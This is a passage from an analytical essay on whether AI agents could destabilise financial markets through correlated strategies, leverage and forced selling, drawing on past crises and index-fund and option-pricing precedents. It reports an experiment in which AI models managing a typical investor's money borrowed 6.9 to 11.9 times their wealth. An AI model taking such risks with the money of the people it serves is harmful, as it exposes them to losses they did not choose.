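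*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that ordinary outsourcing rules deal poorly with firms whose similar models lead them to the same strategies. It also claims that correlated behaviour by people is always intentional. The quantitative funds of 2007 are a counterexample, since they built similar portfolios without knowing about each other. Unintended similarity has a precedent, but a single supplier's power to change so many kinds of decision at once is mostly new. Firms can reduce the risk from such changes by testing each update before they adopt it and keeping an older version of the model during the tests.

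### Lending, deposits and markets without halts

Adrian expects AI to spread through lending as well as trading. It already helps loan officers process information and might later approve loans on its own. Nobody knows how such systems will perform when defaults rise. The closest precedent is the credit ratings of the 2000s.

Adrian also worries that fast automated trading will spread to less liquid markets where firms trade privately with each other. Circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well there. The crises of 1998 and 2022 support this concern, because both centred on markets where no exchange could stop all trading.

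Slow markets limit how quickly AI could cause damage. The owner of a private loan may need weeks to find a buyer, however fast an AI agent decides to sell. But the agent might sell shares instead, as funds with mortgage losses probably did in August 2007, and so spread the losses to a market that had been calm.

Depositors, by contrast, can run on a bank even if they owe no money, follow no trading rule and have seen no price fall. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November that AI agents could speed up bank runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

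### Would AI create forced sellers?

Five of the six episodes involved borrowed money, and in the sixth a formula required the sales. Popular versions of the comparison often leave this out. Scientific American's *ChatGPT on Wall Street Could Be Disastrous, Financial History Shows* goes from the 1987 crash to high-frequency trading and then to ChatGPT without mentioning debt. An article from the broker Interactive Brokers calls similarity "a hidden form of leverage", but this is true only as a metaphor, because similarity makes prices fall further when holders sell but does not force them to sell.

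Markets already have plenty of leverage that AI could make more dangerous. Randall (2026) reports in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* that in August 2026 regulators listed rising borrowing by individual investors among the risks to financial stability. A month earlier, the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had bet heavily on AI-related companies, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet margin calls, according to Fortune (2026).

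Press reports collected by the writer Tae Kim put the fund's leverage at up to about 4, though they differ on its size. At that level, a 25% fall in its assets would have wiped out its equity, and many of its largest holdings fell 40–50% that month. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, attributes a later rally in share prices to the news that another hedge fund, Citadel, had taken over the fund's positions, which removed a forced seller. Goldman Sachs reported that recent selling by technology-focused hedge funds was the largest in its ten-year record. Borrowed money and a shared enthusiasm for AI companies are enough to explain these events, whether or not any AI system chose the trades.

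AI agents might also choose to borrow. Bell, Haghani and White tested this with a game in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026). Four AI models saw front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with market moves removed, and bet on US shares and Treasury bonds. Although the instructions described a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor, the models' average bets on shares ranged from 6.9 to 11.9 times their wealth. At 11.9 times, they would lose more than their entire wealth if the market moved 9% against them, and the US market has moved that far on seven days since 2000.

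No real lender was involved, and real lenders would stop most investors from borrowing so much. People who played the game online with pretend money also took enormous risks. It is more worrying that the models changed their behaviour so easily. When Bell and colleagues told them to read the firm's book on how much to bet, their average share bets fell to between 1.1 and 3.3 times wealth. This change was an improvement, but a bad instruction or update could increase many agents' borrowing just as easily. Shrinking profits could also increase it, as Hall warned.

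AI agents without any debt can still become forced sellers if their owners give them selling rules. Kohli simulated several past crises with AI advisers that followed such rules and managed 10% of the market. In Kohli's sample of shares, the advisers deepened the 2020 fall of 39.7% by 8.6 percentage points and the 1998 fall by 2.5 points. They made the 2008 fall 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached their lowest point. The 8.6-point estimate for 2020 may well be too high, because in reality other investors might have bought when prices fell.

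AI by itself is more likely to produce similar opinions than forced sales. Whether anyone has to sell depends more on lenders and the people who write the AI agents' risk rules.

### Shared methods that caused no crash

All six precedents were chosen because they ended badly, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often shared methods cause crises. Other widely shared methods have not caused a comparable crash by themselves. Traders have used the Black–Scholes option formula and formulas derived from it for half a century, index funds give millions of investors nearly identical portfolios, and lenders have relied on standard credit scores for decades.

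One reply is that a shared method does harm only when its users have a lot of debt or must follow a rule about when to sell. The best check is to compare different uses of the same method.

A trader can use an option formula to set a price without having to sell anything when the market falls. Portfolio insurers used the same mathematics as a rule for selling, with very different results. The contrast isn't perfect, because dealers who sell options often hedge in much the same way as portfolio insurers. *The Darker Side of Options Pricing Theory* warns that other investors may mistake this hedging for informed selling. However, traders who hedge options they have bought do the opposite, buying as the market falls, so some of these trades cancel out.

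Index funds allow an even closer comparison. An ordinary fund owns shares in proportion to their market value, so it doesn't have to trade when prices change. Some exchange-traded funds promise a multiple L of the index's daily return, and must restore their leverage every evening:

required trade = L × (L − 1) × the day's return × the fund's equity at the start of the day

If the index falls 10%, an ordinary fund with equity of 100 sells nothing, but a fund of the same size sells 20 if its leverage, L, is 2 and 60 if L is 3. A fund that bets against the index, with L of −1, also has to sell 20. Anadu, Kruttli and colleagues (2018) found in *The Shift from Active to Passive Investing* that some passive strategies amplify volatility, but that the growth of passive investing has reduced some of the risks from client withdrawals.

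When a borrower's credit score drops, the bank usually keeps the loan, so shared credit scores don't create a wave of selling. But credit ratings on securities did much of their damage before anyone had to sell. Banks could redesign a security until the rating agencies' software gave it a AAA rating, whereas a person can't change a credit history as easily. A shared belief can therefore be harmful even without a rule that triggers selling, if people can design products around its mistakes. This could happen with AI that approves loans, if lenders or borrowers learn what it overlooks.

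The reply also risks being circular, because most large markets contain borrowed money, and after a crash it is easy to find someone who had borrowed too much. Leverage and heavy selling do not always lead to a crisis. For example, the gilt market kept working when hedge funds cut their positions in spring 2026.

The reply explains why index funds and option prices have been fairly safe, but not how likely the next shared method is to cause a crash. To estimate that, researchers would have to list widely used methods regardless of how they turned out, record their users' debts and selling rules, and only then count the crashes.
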